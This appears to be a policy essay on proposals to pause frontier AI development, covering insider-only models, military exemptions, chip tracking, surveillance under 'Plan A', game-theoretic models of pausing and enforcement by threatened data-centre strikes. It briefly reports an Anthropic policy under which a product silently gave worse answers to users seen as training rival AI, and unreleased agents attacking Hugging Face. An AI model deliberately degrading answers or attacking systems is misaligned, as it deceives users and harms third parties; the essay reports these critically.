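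In an ordinary race, a rival three months behind the leader has an equally good model three months later, so the leader stays ahead only by building a better one. If governments froze all training for two years, the leader would be the only one with a model that good for 27 months. It could also run more copies of it, because none of its chips would be busy training a successor.

Some people at the companies already want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Mills describes a version in which outsiders would benefit through products for science, mathematics or business, without direct access to the model. There is a good safety argument for this. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April, it said the model could break into every major operating system and web browser. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models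 to improve safety* that the company's current pause on general releases is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

Withholding a model protects the public from malicious customers, but not from the model or the company's staff. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were unreleased. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

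Konwinski objects that private companies end up deciding who may work at the frontier and which lines of research they may follow. His example is an Anthropic policy under which the company's product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. The company reversed the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski's complaint is that Anthropic thought the decision was its to make. The example is small and ended well, but it shows a company using its control of a model against competitors when no pause was in force and customers could still go elsewhere.

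His remedy is a research commons, in which universities, companies and governments would share frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. He admits it could not match the largest companies' budgets. This would matter less during a pause that capped capabilities, because the commons would have years to catch up. If the pause froze training instead, the commons could not catch up and would depend on the companies for access to their models.

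A better-drafted pause could address this by covering use as well as training. The AI Futures Project's list of near-term policies includes limiting the gap between the models that a company's employees use and those available to everyone else. Even 1a3orn (2026), a severe critic of the project's Plan A, supports this limit in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, arguing that equality between insiders and outsiders would help people understand AI and share its benefits. The rule could require a company either to release its best model or to stop using it. If the model were too dangerous to release, the company would have to stop using it, which it would not want to do during a security crisis if the model were its best tool for security research.

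Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators, who are a partial substitute. They can find out what insiders do with a private model and object to it, but they don't give the public or a rival company an equally good model to defend itself with. Pope's worry about lasting inequality of access is therefore more pressing than it was in 2023, and no measure that companies have adopted removes it.

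### An exemption for national security

One objection to regulating AI is that it would put the United States behind China. Kahn notes that the government could exempt models developed specifically for national security, but says this is probably a bad idea. Legislators might still find it tempting, because an exemption would win the defence ministry's support and would sound prudent as long as anyone suspected a foreign government of cheating.

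The effect of a military exemption depends on what everyone else is doing. In a race, a military AI project is one of several at the frontier, and probably not the best. During a freeze on civilian training, it would be the only one still advancing. If the freeze lasted three years and the military project advanced at half the ordinary speed, it would gain 18 months of progress while every company stayed where it was. At twice the ordinary speed, with AI doing much of the research, it would gain 72 months. So the stricter the civilian pause, the greater the advantage an exemption gives its holder. A ceiling that rises for everyone reduces this advantage, which is a point in favour of Plan A over a complete halt.

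Such a project would also be secret, and officials could choose its staff for loyalty. It would provide the exclusive access that makes insider control possible, and the government running it would also command an army.

The government could build on work it already does with AI companies. Futurism cites a Financial Times report that in June Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic spying, to use Mythos for cyberwarfare against potential enemies such as China and Iran. Anthropic was still refusing to release the model to the public at the time. Claude had also helped to select targets for strikes in Iran, although Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. A company can evidently refuse some military uses while supporting others, but it would no longer have a say if the exempted work moved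 into a government laboratory.

The case for some exemption is serious. A government needs people who understand the most dangerous systems, if only to recognise them in another country's data centre, and it has to protect its own networks against existing models. But most of this work uses existing models or tests new ones, so a pause could allow it without allowing anyone to train a more capable system. Kahn compares this to the Cold War, which the United States won while regulating the manufacture and transport of nuclear material fairly strictly.

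Amodei would let the military use AI but make its weapons subject to the constitution. He wants fully autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human officers. Those rules would make a coup using drones harder, but they would not stop a secret project from getting ahead, because they limit how an army uses AI, not how fast the army develops it.

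### Control of chips, and sight of what people ask

A government that enforces a pause has to know who owns large numbers of chips and, to some extent, what the chips are doing. It may then use this knowledge for other purposes.

Even without a pause, governments have used their power over access to AI. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and by August the British government was assessing how losing frontier models would affect its economy and security, according to Kahn's summary of a Financial Times report. Some of Trump's allies disliked such restrictions. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks warned the restrictions could undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race. A permanent system for licensing chips and models would make decisions to restrict access quicker and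 harder to contest.

Amodei's June proposal partly addresses Pope's concern about approval panels. The government could block a model only for one of the four listed risks, which is the kind of narrow safety grounds Pope had asked for, and the law would have to protect against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. That protection would depend on the courts, however, because an official who wanted to punish a company could probably find a cybersecurity risk in almost any frontier model.

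Plan A would go much further than licensing. By 1a3orn's account, nearly all the world's AI computing power would run finished models for users, in places where governments could read the traffic as plain text through taps on the optical cables. The plan also includes zero data retention, a promise that the provider stores neither a user's questions nor the answers. But it caps the amount of computing power that can run under this promise. The caps, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, are:

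| Privacy rule | Worldwide cap (H100 equivalents) | Share of the total if every cap is full |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100,000 | about one millionth |
| Probabilistic zero data retention | 100 million | about one thousandth |
| No such promise | 100 billion | about 99.9% |

1a3orn also complains that the fully private systems would be comparatively stupid. Plan A would ban further advanced open-weight models, so nobody could get around this by running a good model on their own machine.

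He also complains that nothing enforces the promise. The threat to destroy data centres protects the agreement on AI development, but the plan has no comparable way to stop either government from reading its citizens' conversations. The privacy rules could be dropped without the rest of the plan, and 1a3orn expects somebody to drop them. He asks readers to imagine the government having physical access to every file on their computers, and thinks access to their conversations would be worse, because in the future Plan A describes, people would use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns.

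Governments already control nuclear material and dangerous chemicals without becoming totalitarian, which is a common answer to this concern. The comparison holds for a rule about who may own a large data centre, but not for the optical taps, because the traffic they monitor can include political activity such as planning an election campaign.

Kokotajlo replied under 1a3orn's post that he thinks the possibilities for surveillance are worse under the other plans his group compares, except Plan S, because Plan A's openness and larger number of frontier developers would make abuse harder. He conceded that Plan A "would still work OK" without the ban on open weights and with a much larger share of private use.

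That concession means most of the surveillance is optional. Allowing open weights would give terrorists the help that the ban is meant to deny them. Raising the caps on private use carries less risk, though some dangerous requests would go unrecorded. If Kokotajlo is right that the plan can work even so, the present caps are hard to justify.

Other readers asked how much would change. One wrote that the American government could in theory already spy on conversations with closed models and with open models on rented servers, so the main loss would be models that people run themselves, and few people do that. 1a3orn replied that medium-sized companies also run open models on their own servers, and that other firms sell private access to them. He compared the benefit to that of strong encryption, which helps even people who don't use it, because they can switch to it if they need to and the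 government cannot treat the few who do use it as suspects. He admitted that the chance of open weights surviving an intelligence explosion was "pretty low" in any case. Another commenter described the legal difference. At present the government can make a company hand over stored conversations when it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing, and would have to lie to the company to get others, but with access to the hardware it would not have to ask the company for them.

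Less intrusive pauses are possible. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a reply to the surveillance objection published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that home computers can stay free of controls for now, because a government would need roughly 5 to 10% of the world's computers to build a dangerous AI on them and could not gather that many secretly. Plan A suggests tradable quotas, or chips redesigned so that they cannot train AI, if production of consumer hardware seems likely to reach about twice its present level. Monitoring would therefore begin in data centres and might reach homes later.

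A plain halt to training would need less monitoring of conversations than Plan A does, if inspectors could tell training from ordinary use without reading anyone's messages. Plan A needs more because it lets AI use grow enormously while forbidding some uses. Kokotajlo probably exempts Plan S from his comparison because far less AI would be running under it, which would leave far less to monitor.

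### Safeguards that the people in charge can drop

A reader called Thane generalised the complaint about privacy. Thane argued that for any plan that manages the dangers of AI and also limits the power of those who carry it out, there is always a similar plan that manages the dangers equally well without the limits. The companies and governments in charge would rationally choose the second plan because it would give them more power, and by then nobody else could stop them. Thane's example is Plan A without zero data retention. Washington and Beijing would be as safe from each other's AI as under the full plan, but each could read its citizens' conversations.

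Put this way, the argument seems to imply that constitutional limits on a president would not last either. A president might prefer a similar constitution without courts and elections, yet many constitutions have lasted for generations, partly because presidents depend on people who have their own reasons to keep the limits. Thane could reply that AI can replace those people, as Forethought warns. That reply is fair for the end of a pause, when AI is at or above the level of the best human experts, but weaker for the beginning, when the people who write the rules still depend on everyone else.

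The argument also applies to Plan S, which Thane prefers and believes is the only plan that can avoid concentrating power. A small change to Plan S could leave everybody stopped except for one secret laboratory belonging to the governments that enforce the halt. That laboratory would be more valuable than under Plan A, for the same reason that a military exemption would be. An unregulated race is also close to an outcome in which the winner keeps everything.

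Kokotajlo made this last point in his replies. He accepted that the United States and China could start Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but asked whether that wasn't equally an argument against the other plans. He also thinks concentration comes in degrees, and that a consortium of several governments, some of them real democracies, would be "way less bad than a single global dictator". He conceded that advanced AI concentrates power by default and that this would be very hard to resist, but he thinks Plan A does about as well as any plan available, "except maybe Plan S".

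This is persuasive as a comparison with a race that one company or country wins outright. It is less persuasive as a defence of the consortium, because Plan A doesn't settle how the consortium would make decisions. In the scenario, when American and Chinese regulators disagree about a risky training method, the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until one gives way. The general rule is that a practice is banned when most nations think it unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". 1a3orn doubts that democracies other than the United States would have much influence, since China would object to any arrangement in which they could outvote it. Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to impose, and would gladly adopt a better structure if somebody proposed one.

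Thane's argument is most useful for sorting safeguards by who would be harmed by losing them. The United States and China each need to see the other's research for their own security, so neither could drop the publication rule without alarming the other. Zero data retention protects only ordinary users, so two governments that agreed to abandon it would not be cheating each other. Such a safeguard needs a defender with some power inside the agreement. One commenter suggested that European governments might want to process state secrets on a shared European AI. They would therefore audit it to make sure none of them was spying on the others, which would also give private customers a service they could trust. 1a3orn didn't expect Europe to offer foreigners anything so secure, and would rather rely on startups.

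## Whether rivals would agree to pause

Washington and Beijing would have to agree to a pause before they could drop its safeguards. In September 2026, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He also ruled out working with China on AI, and *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." So far the plainest refusal has come from the United States, although people who doubt that a pause could happen often expect China to refuse.

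### What stopping does to a lead

In a unilateral pause, one developer or country stops regardless of what the others do. In a conditional pause, it promises to stop if the others stop too. In a negotiated pause, the parties agree on terms and then stop together.

If a leader three months ahead stops alone while its rival keeps working at the same speed, the rival catches up in three months and is nine months ahead after a year. A rival that relied on the leader's models might slow down without them. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Daniel Kokotajlo's 80,000 Hours interview, write that he now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress. If the rival fell to half speed, it would need six months to catch up. A short pause would then use up less of the lead, but a pause of several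 years would still erase it.

A leader could also try to pause for slightly less time than its lead over its rivals. In the 2023 debate about pausing, this was called a "surgical pause". Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* gives an example in which the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West could stop for just under two years and still be first. With the lead of about three months that Raschka measured in released models, the same reasoning gives a pause of just under three months. The leader would have to know how close dangerous AI was and how far behind its rival was, and both are hard to judge when the best models are private.

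Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in that debate, predicted that governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead, and that the researchers who cared least about safety would move to labs in those countries. As those countries caught up, political pressure to end the pause would grow. A voluntary pause among companies has a similar problem, because the companies most worried about safety are the most likely to stop.

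A promise to pause only if rivals do the same requires nothing of a lab until they do, so nobody's lead changes in the meantime. Anthropic moved towards this position during 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reports that in February the company dropped its promise not to train any model unless it could be certain beforehand that its safeguards would be adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". In June, Anthropic wrote that a pause by one lab would change which lab leads but accomplish little else. It expected to slow down or pause if the means of checking existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it did not commit to doing so. Anthropic also said that a credible pause has to specify what triggers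 it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it did not propose answers.

A negotiated freeze preserves existing leads, while a capability ceiling lets followers catch up, so the leader and the followers will want different agreements. Bargaining over this takes time. Anthropic points out that arms control regimes such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took decades to build, and thinks AI doesn't allow that long. Countries could instead stop training before they bargain. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 describes Plan A, under which countries would declare their computing infrastructure, then halt all new training runs, then negotiate at length, and resume training only under the new rules.

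### Two games

Game theorists describe this kind of choice with a table of payoffs. Each number in the tables below is your payoff from a combination of choices, and your rival faces the same numbers. The numbers are invented and only illustrate how a decision depends on the order and size of the payoffs.

The usual pessimism about a pause treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival pauses | Rival races |
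|---|---|---|
| You pause | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 5 | 1 |

If your rival pauses, you get 5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If your rival races, you get 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better in both cases, so both sides race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Trust doesn't help, because the advantage of racing grows as you become more confident that your rival will pause. If *p* is the probability that your rival pauses, you get 3*p* on average by pausing and 5*p* + (1 − *p*) by racing, a difference of 1 + *p*.

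A stag hunt has different payoffs. It is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 2 |

Here each government does best by matching its rival's choice. If *p* is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better when *p* is greater than two-thirds. Two governments that both want a pause can still race because each doubts that the other will pause.

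The required two-thirds chance that all rivals stop becomes harder to reach as the number of rivals grows. Nolan presumes that the labs Anthropic wants to stop alongside it include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. If a single lab that kept racing would spoil the pause, and each of these four is independently 90% likely to stop, the chance that all four stop is about 66%, just below two-thirds.

Beliefs about the danger of AI can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma above, anyone who races has a probability *d* of losing control of its AI, which leaves it with 0. Racing against a rival that pauses is then worth 5(1 − *d*), while pausing alongside it is still worth 3. If *d* is 10%, racing is worth 4.5 and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If *d* is above 40%, pausing is the better reply to a pause and the game is a stag hunt. If *d* is 50%,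 pausing is the better choice when the rival is more than 50% likely to pause.

This explains much of the disagreement between Trump and Kokotajlo. Trump compared warnings about AI to climate change and other things he calls hoaxes, which puts *d* near zero. Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. He also says this risk makes nuclear history an imperfect guide, because a country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident and destroy it, so a government could want a bigger arsenal without fearing the arsenal itself.

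Fear of losing control of an AI makes winning the race less attractive, but a country can't remove the danger by pausing alone. If its rival carries on and loses control of an AI that harms everyone, the country that paused suffers too.

Verification helps with both problems. Suppose a country that pauses has a probability *q* of catching a cheat early enough to start racing again, so that both countries get the 1 they would have got from racing all along. In the original prisoner's dilemma, cheating is then worth 5 − 4*q* instead of 5, and the victim expects *q* instead of 0. Cheating against an honest rival is no longer worthwhile when *q* is above 50%. At 75%, cheating is worth 2 and being cheated is worth 0.75, so pausing is the better choice if the rival is more than 20% likely to pause. Anthropic is not optimistic that inspectors could catch covert training that reliably. It thinks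 training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that the incentive to defect quietly is "enormous".

A conditional promise to pause also needs verification to work. If your rival believes that you will copy whatever it does, it can no longer expect to get 5 by racing while you pause. It has to choose between 3 for a joint pause and 1 for a race, so it should pause. But it has to believe that you would notice if it kept racing, and that if it paused, you would pause too, even though you could get 5 by racing.

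### Amodei's two statements

On 30 November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. On 6 December he wrote on X that the American industry should not pause alone, but that he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause" that included China (The News International, *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026). He thought such a pause was very unlikely, and especially unlikely to last long, but wrote that "we should try".

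The statements agree about a pause by the United States alone, and about feasibility, since something with a very low chance of happening is close to infeasible. Whether they agree about desirability depends on what Amodei meant by "pausing" in November. If China took part and inspectors could check that it had stopped, the worry about authoritarian states would mostly disappear. His other two reasons, that a pause would delay AI's benefits and that safe development is possible without one, count against every pause, including the one he supported six days later. The statements are consistent if he was thinking in November of a pause that China wouldn't join. That is a fair reading, because he put the point about authoritarian states first, but he did not say so explicitly.

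Amodei also wrote in the November essay that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This promise does not depend on what others do, so it is in some tension with Kaplan's view that stopping alone helps nobody.

AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) describes the route Amodei thinks is more realistic. Advanced democracies would introduce controls, including security and export measures that hold China back, while China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds limits on distillation to the controls. Neither side would have to trust the other, because each would slow down for its own reasons. However, this relies on China's leaders fearing AI, while American export controls give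 them another reason to hurry.

There is a little evidence of such fear. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for a faster start on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks". But a security ministry could want closer supervision of AI without wanting less AI.

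### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project replied to Amodei's November essay the day after it appeared. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He argues that the United States should then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. American development should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race. In that case, he thinks the United States should go as slowly as it can without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

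This is a unilateral pause meant to bring about a negotiated one. The signal is believable because a country that only pretended to want a deal would be reluctant to give up part of its lead. If Beijing thinks it is in a stag hunt but doubts the United States, a visible American halt could convince it that the chance of American good faith is above two-thirds, and it would then do best to stop as well. But the halt gives Beijing a reason to race harder if it thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

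China could also agree to negotiate and then stall. The United States would lose up to a month of its lead for each month of talks during an American halt, so with a lead of about three months, the pause would need an early deadline. Lifland's condition would let the United States resume if Beijing "seems determined to race", but a stalling government would try to avoid giving that impression.

Lifland is more willing than Amodei to take this risk because he thinks safety needs more time. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk from AI very small, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". The lead is only months, though, so it is too short for Amodei's plan as well. Unless export controls lengthen it a great deal, Amodei needs Chinese restraint almost as much as Lifland does.

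Neither is counting on it. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A gives it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

### Would China want a deal because it is behind?

China has neither accepted nor rejected a pause. After Amodei's September essay called for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Castillo and Chan report that Xi has called for a global AI governance framework. When a journalist asked on 8 December about Amodei's support for a global pause, spokeswoman Mao Ning called for "genuine multilateralism" and a "global governance framework based on broad consensus". She said China must gauge the right level of regulation and keep AI from getting out of control.

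Little can be concluded from Mao's answer, because the question was about a businessman's post and no American government has offered China a pause. The two governments did agree in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Britain may provide another opening. The Chinese-language *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency next year to get an agreement on regulating AI safety.

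With no offer to judge by, the case for expecting China to agree rests on its interests. Astral Codex Ten explains that Plan A expects China to agree because it shares American worries about disruption and extinction, and because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. In the prisoner's dilemma, winning was worth 5 and a joint pause 3. A country with a 20% chance of winning, and nothing if it loses, can expect 1 from racing, so it should choose the pause even if it thinks AI is perfectly safe.

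1a3orn doubts that China sees itself this way. In July he put the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, but listed many technologies in which China leads, including batteries, solar panels, industrial and humanoid robots, drones and electricity generation. He was unsure whether the eight-month lead would grow or shrink, whether AI would advance fast enough for such a lead to bring overall dominance, and whether Beijing would recognise this if it were true. Plan A needs a favourable answer to all three questions. If each favourable answer were 60% likely given the ones before, the chance of getting all three would be about one in five.

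China's strategy also suits a country that is content to be second for a while. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls it "fast follow". China is working to catch up in chip production, where it is very far behind, and is most likely to dominate in applying AI, because it already outdoes the United States in most advanced manufacturing. A government that believes in this strategy may accept a few months' lag in models without seeing it as the start of a defeat. 1a3orn thinks it would be a big change for a rising, confident power to decide within a few years that it needed one of the most invasive deals in history to avoid its downfall.

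Kokotajlo conceded in reply that it "significantly undermines" his group's argument if China catches up or fails to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he added that if China were catching up, the United States would be keener on a deal, since whoever is falling behind has more reason to want one. 1a3orn accepted this.

The exchange shifts the difficulty to the leading country. With an 80% chance of winning, the leader has an expected payoff of 4 from racing and should turn down a joint pause worth 3. If it also thinks there is a 30% chance that the winner loses control of its AI, its expected payoff from racing falls to 2.8 and it should agree. So a follower may agree just because it is weak, but a leader confident of winning should agree only if it also fears losing control of its AI. Trump is confident and not afraid, and *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*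 (Superville and Tang, 2026) quotes him as saying that he wants to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins".

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's terms face the same difficulty. The plan would attract China by offering access to algorithms, time for Chinese firms to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. These are the concessions Washington is most likely to find unacceptable, while a deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. This objection is strong as long as American leaders think they are winning comfortably. It would weaken if they came to fear AI more, or if China drew so close that the concessions would give away little.

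### Threatening each other's data centres

Even if both countries signed, they would need a way to make each other comply. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that even if monitors could reliably detect cheating, governments that complied would have no means of enforcing a pause on a large and powerful country that didn't. Plan A would enforce the pause by threatening to destroy a cheating country's data centres, which it calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

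Each country would also threaten to disable the other's chips. As Forethought explains, American chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. A country that detected a breach would stop sending these messages as well as bombing the data centres in Mongolia and Canada. Kokotajlo wants progress to be reversible, so that if the deal collapses, the computing power built under it is lost and the race restarts from roughly where it was before. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both sides believed the threat, the value of racing against a rival that pauses would fall from 5 to below 3.

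Davidson doubts whether anyone would carry out the threat, largely because of the damage it would do. Destroying data centres isn't enough if the country that cheated can quickly rebuild them, so each country would also have to leave its chip factories and AI-run industry open to attack. By the time the threat mattered most, carrying it out would mean destroying most of the physical economy. As a hint of the politics, he notes that the chipmaker Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips.

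China would have a further reason to hesitate before striking. In Davidson's figures for 2040, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%. Each would also keep some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in proportion to its share before the deal, which is 80% for the United States and 8% for China. If both countries' data centres were destroyed, China's computing power would fall from more than half of the United States' to a tenth. An American government that understood this might doubt that China would ever strike.

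The attack would also have to be quick, because a cheating country might prepare to disrupt the other side's military, fly in troops to defend its own data centres and secretly disable any means of shutting down its chips remotely. Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces well away from its own data centres. This would help against the troops, but it wouldn't prevent a country from disabling the remote shutdown.

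1a3orn objects that a government would have no clear signal that it was time to strike. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar stations can detect missiles and bombers, and each side knows that the other would see a launch. He argues that a dangerous advance in AI would be more like a nuclear attack whose only sign was a group of quarrelsome experts agreeing that it had happened, or might have.

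Suppose a government thinks that losing the race would be twice as bad as losing its data centres, and that a strike would certainly prevent the defeat. It should strike only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival has cheated. A cheat therefore need only hide enough to keep the other side's confidence below half. Davidson expects a cheat to copy its models and methods elsewhere before a strike, so the strike might not prevent the defeat, and the government would need to be even surer of the cheating.

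Davidson's possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without a human decision when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also make unclear signals of a violation more dangerous, because a false alarm could wreck both economies and nobody could stop it.

A country might also use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. 1a3orn suggests that if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' computing power. Chinese leaders might worry about an unstable American president. Each country now faces a vague risk that AI will get out of control, but the deal would give its main rival a definite way to cripple its economy.

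1a3orn thinks the lack of a procedure for settling disputes could prevent the Plan A deal altogether. Countries sign agreements partly to replace contests of strength with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system is supposed to. A government considering Plan A would want to know what happens between the first complaint and the bombing. In the scenario, the presidents bargain and threaten each other. He asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". He also suspects the gap is no accident, since any procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China.

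The "continue" messages could partly fix this by allowing smaller penalties than destruction, such as switching off a tenth of a country's chips for a week while inspectors investigated a complaint. A government would need much less certainty to do that than to start a bombing campaign. Smaller penalties would still not settle who decides whether a complaint is justified.

In Kokotajlo's account, the deal would rely less on rules than on constant contact, with hundreds of officials on each side talking every day and settling problems as they arose. In the interview he compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs planned together continually even though the two countries had recently been close to enemies and the Soviets were spying on the atomic bomb project. The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate closely without trusting each other. But the wartime allies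 shared an obvious enemy, and their cooperation broke down soon after they defeated it.

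## Whether a ban on training could be enforced

A threat to destroy a cheating country's data centres works only if its rivals notice the cheating. To enforce a pause, governments would need to know where the world's AI chips are and roughly what people are using them for. They would also need a rule that slows AI development when everyone obeys it, and the most obvious rule slows it very little.

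### What a ban has to cover

AI research continues without large training runs, which seem the natural thing to ban because they take months and fill whole data centres. In December, Lifland estimated how much Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training would delay dangerous capabilities. His group's model gave a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

During those six weeks, researchers can keep testing methods in small experiments, preparing data and improving existing models. They can also use the chips that the large run would have occupied. The run then starts with better methods, which makes up for most of the lost time.

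A waiting period does more, because it slows the research itself. Lifland estimates that the 60- to 90-day wait Amodei recommends would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer because each generation of AI researchers starts work late, and these delays add up. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively, if the company kept to the rule throughout. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and the estimate for 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

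A limit on research computing would do even more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's computing power that may be spent on making AI more capable. In their example, the share falls from about two-thirds to a fifth, and most of the freed chips serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) recommends combining such a cap with a waiting period, because the cap works immediately and the waiting period has more effect later.

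All these numbers come from one small group that wants a much longer slowdown, so the ranking deserves more trust than the exact delays. The ranking makes sense even without the model, because a pause on large training runs that leaves research alone would mostly postpone developers' use of what they have learned.

The draft treaty that the AI Futures Project cites for Plan S therefore restricts research as well as training. It appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence.

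### Finding the chips

Enforcement would start at the factory, because very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process that most AI chips need. One company, ASML, makes the essential lithography machines. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could fairly easily follow new chips from these factories to registered buildings, although China is developing its own supply chain.

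Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would tell chip factories to supply only licensed customers, and both would send auditors. Some of this already exists. In January 2026, as part of a policy for selling certain chips to China, the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to identify their customers, certify the physical security of their customers' customers and have an outside laboratory check each chip's performance, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The article compares Plan A's system to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, and its guess is that the system would raise chip prices by a few percent.

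Chips already sold are harder to track. Most are in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records lead to many of the others. Plan A estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

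Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips a government can lose track of. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. That is about 3% of the world's stock at the time, twice the share expected to be missed under Plan A. Indictments and press investigations account for fewer than 300,000. One of the two methods behind the estimate uses the central assumption that only a quarter of diverted computing power comes to light.

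This comparison is a little unfair to Plan A, because the United States was trying to stop the trade without China's help, and selling the chips is legal inside China. Under an agreement, both governments would be searching, and inspectors could enter the Chinese data centres where many of the smuggled chips presumably work. But if the Chinese government wanted to cheat, it could hide chips that appear in no American record.

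A pause that starts early also has fewer chips to find and would leave fewer unfound. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the Plan A scenario has about 200 million at the start of 2029. The chips smuggled by 2025 would be only 0.3% of the 2029 stock, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share. Missing 1.5% of the stock would leave about 330,000 H100-equivalents unmonitored at the end of 2025 and 3 million at the start of 2029.

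The draft treaty would give each country 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared site. Chips in large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger building and use them remotely. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

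If one country suspected an undeclared site in another, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Blocking one would look suspicious, and both countries would still have satellites, spies and informants. The treaty would promise informants asylum to protect them.

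### What a covert project could do

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage if it hid 1.5% of the world's chips and used them to build the most dangerous military AI it could.

The project would have enough chips for a big training run, so a shortage of them would not be what slowed it. In one branch of the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them were used for one run at half capacity, they would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about half an hour. Even if poor connections made them a hundred times slower, they would pass it in less than three days.

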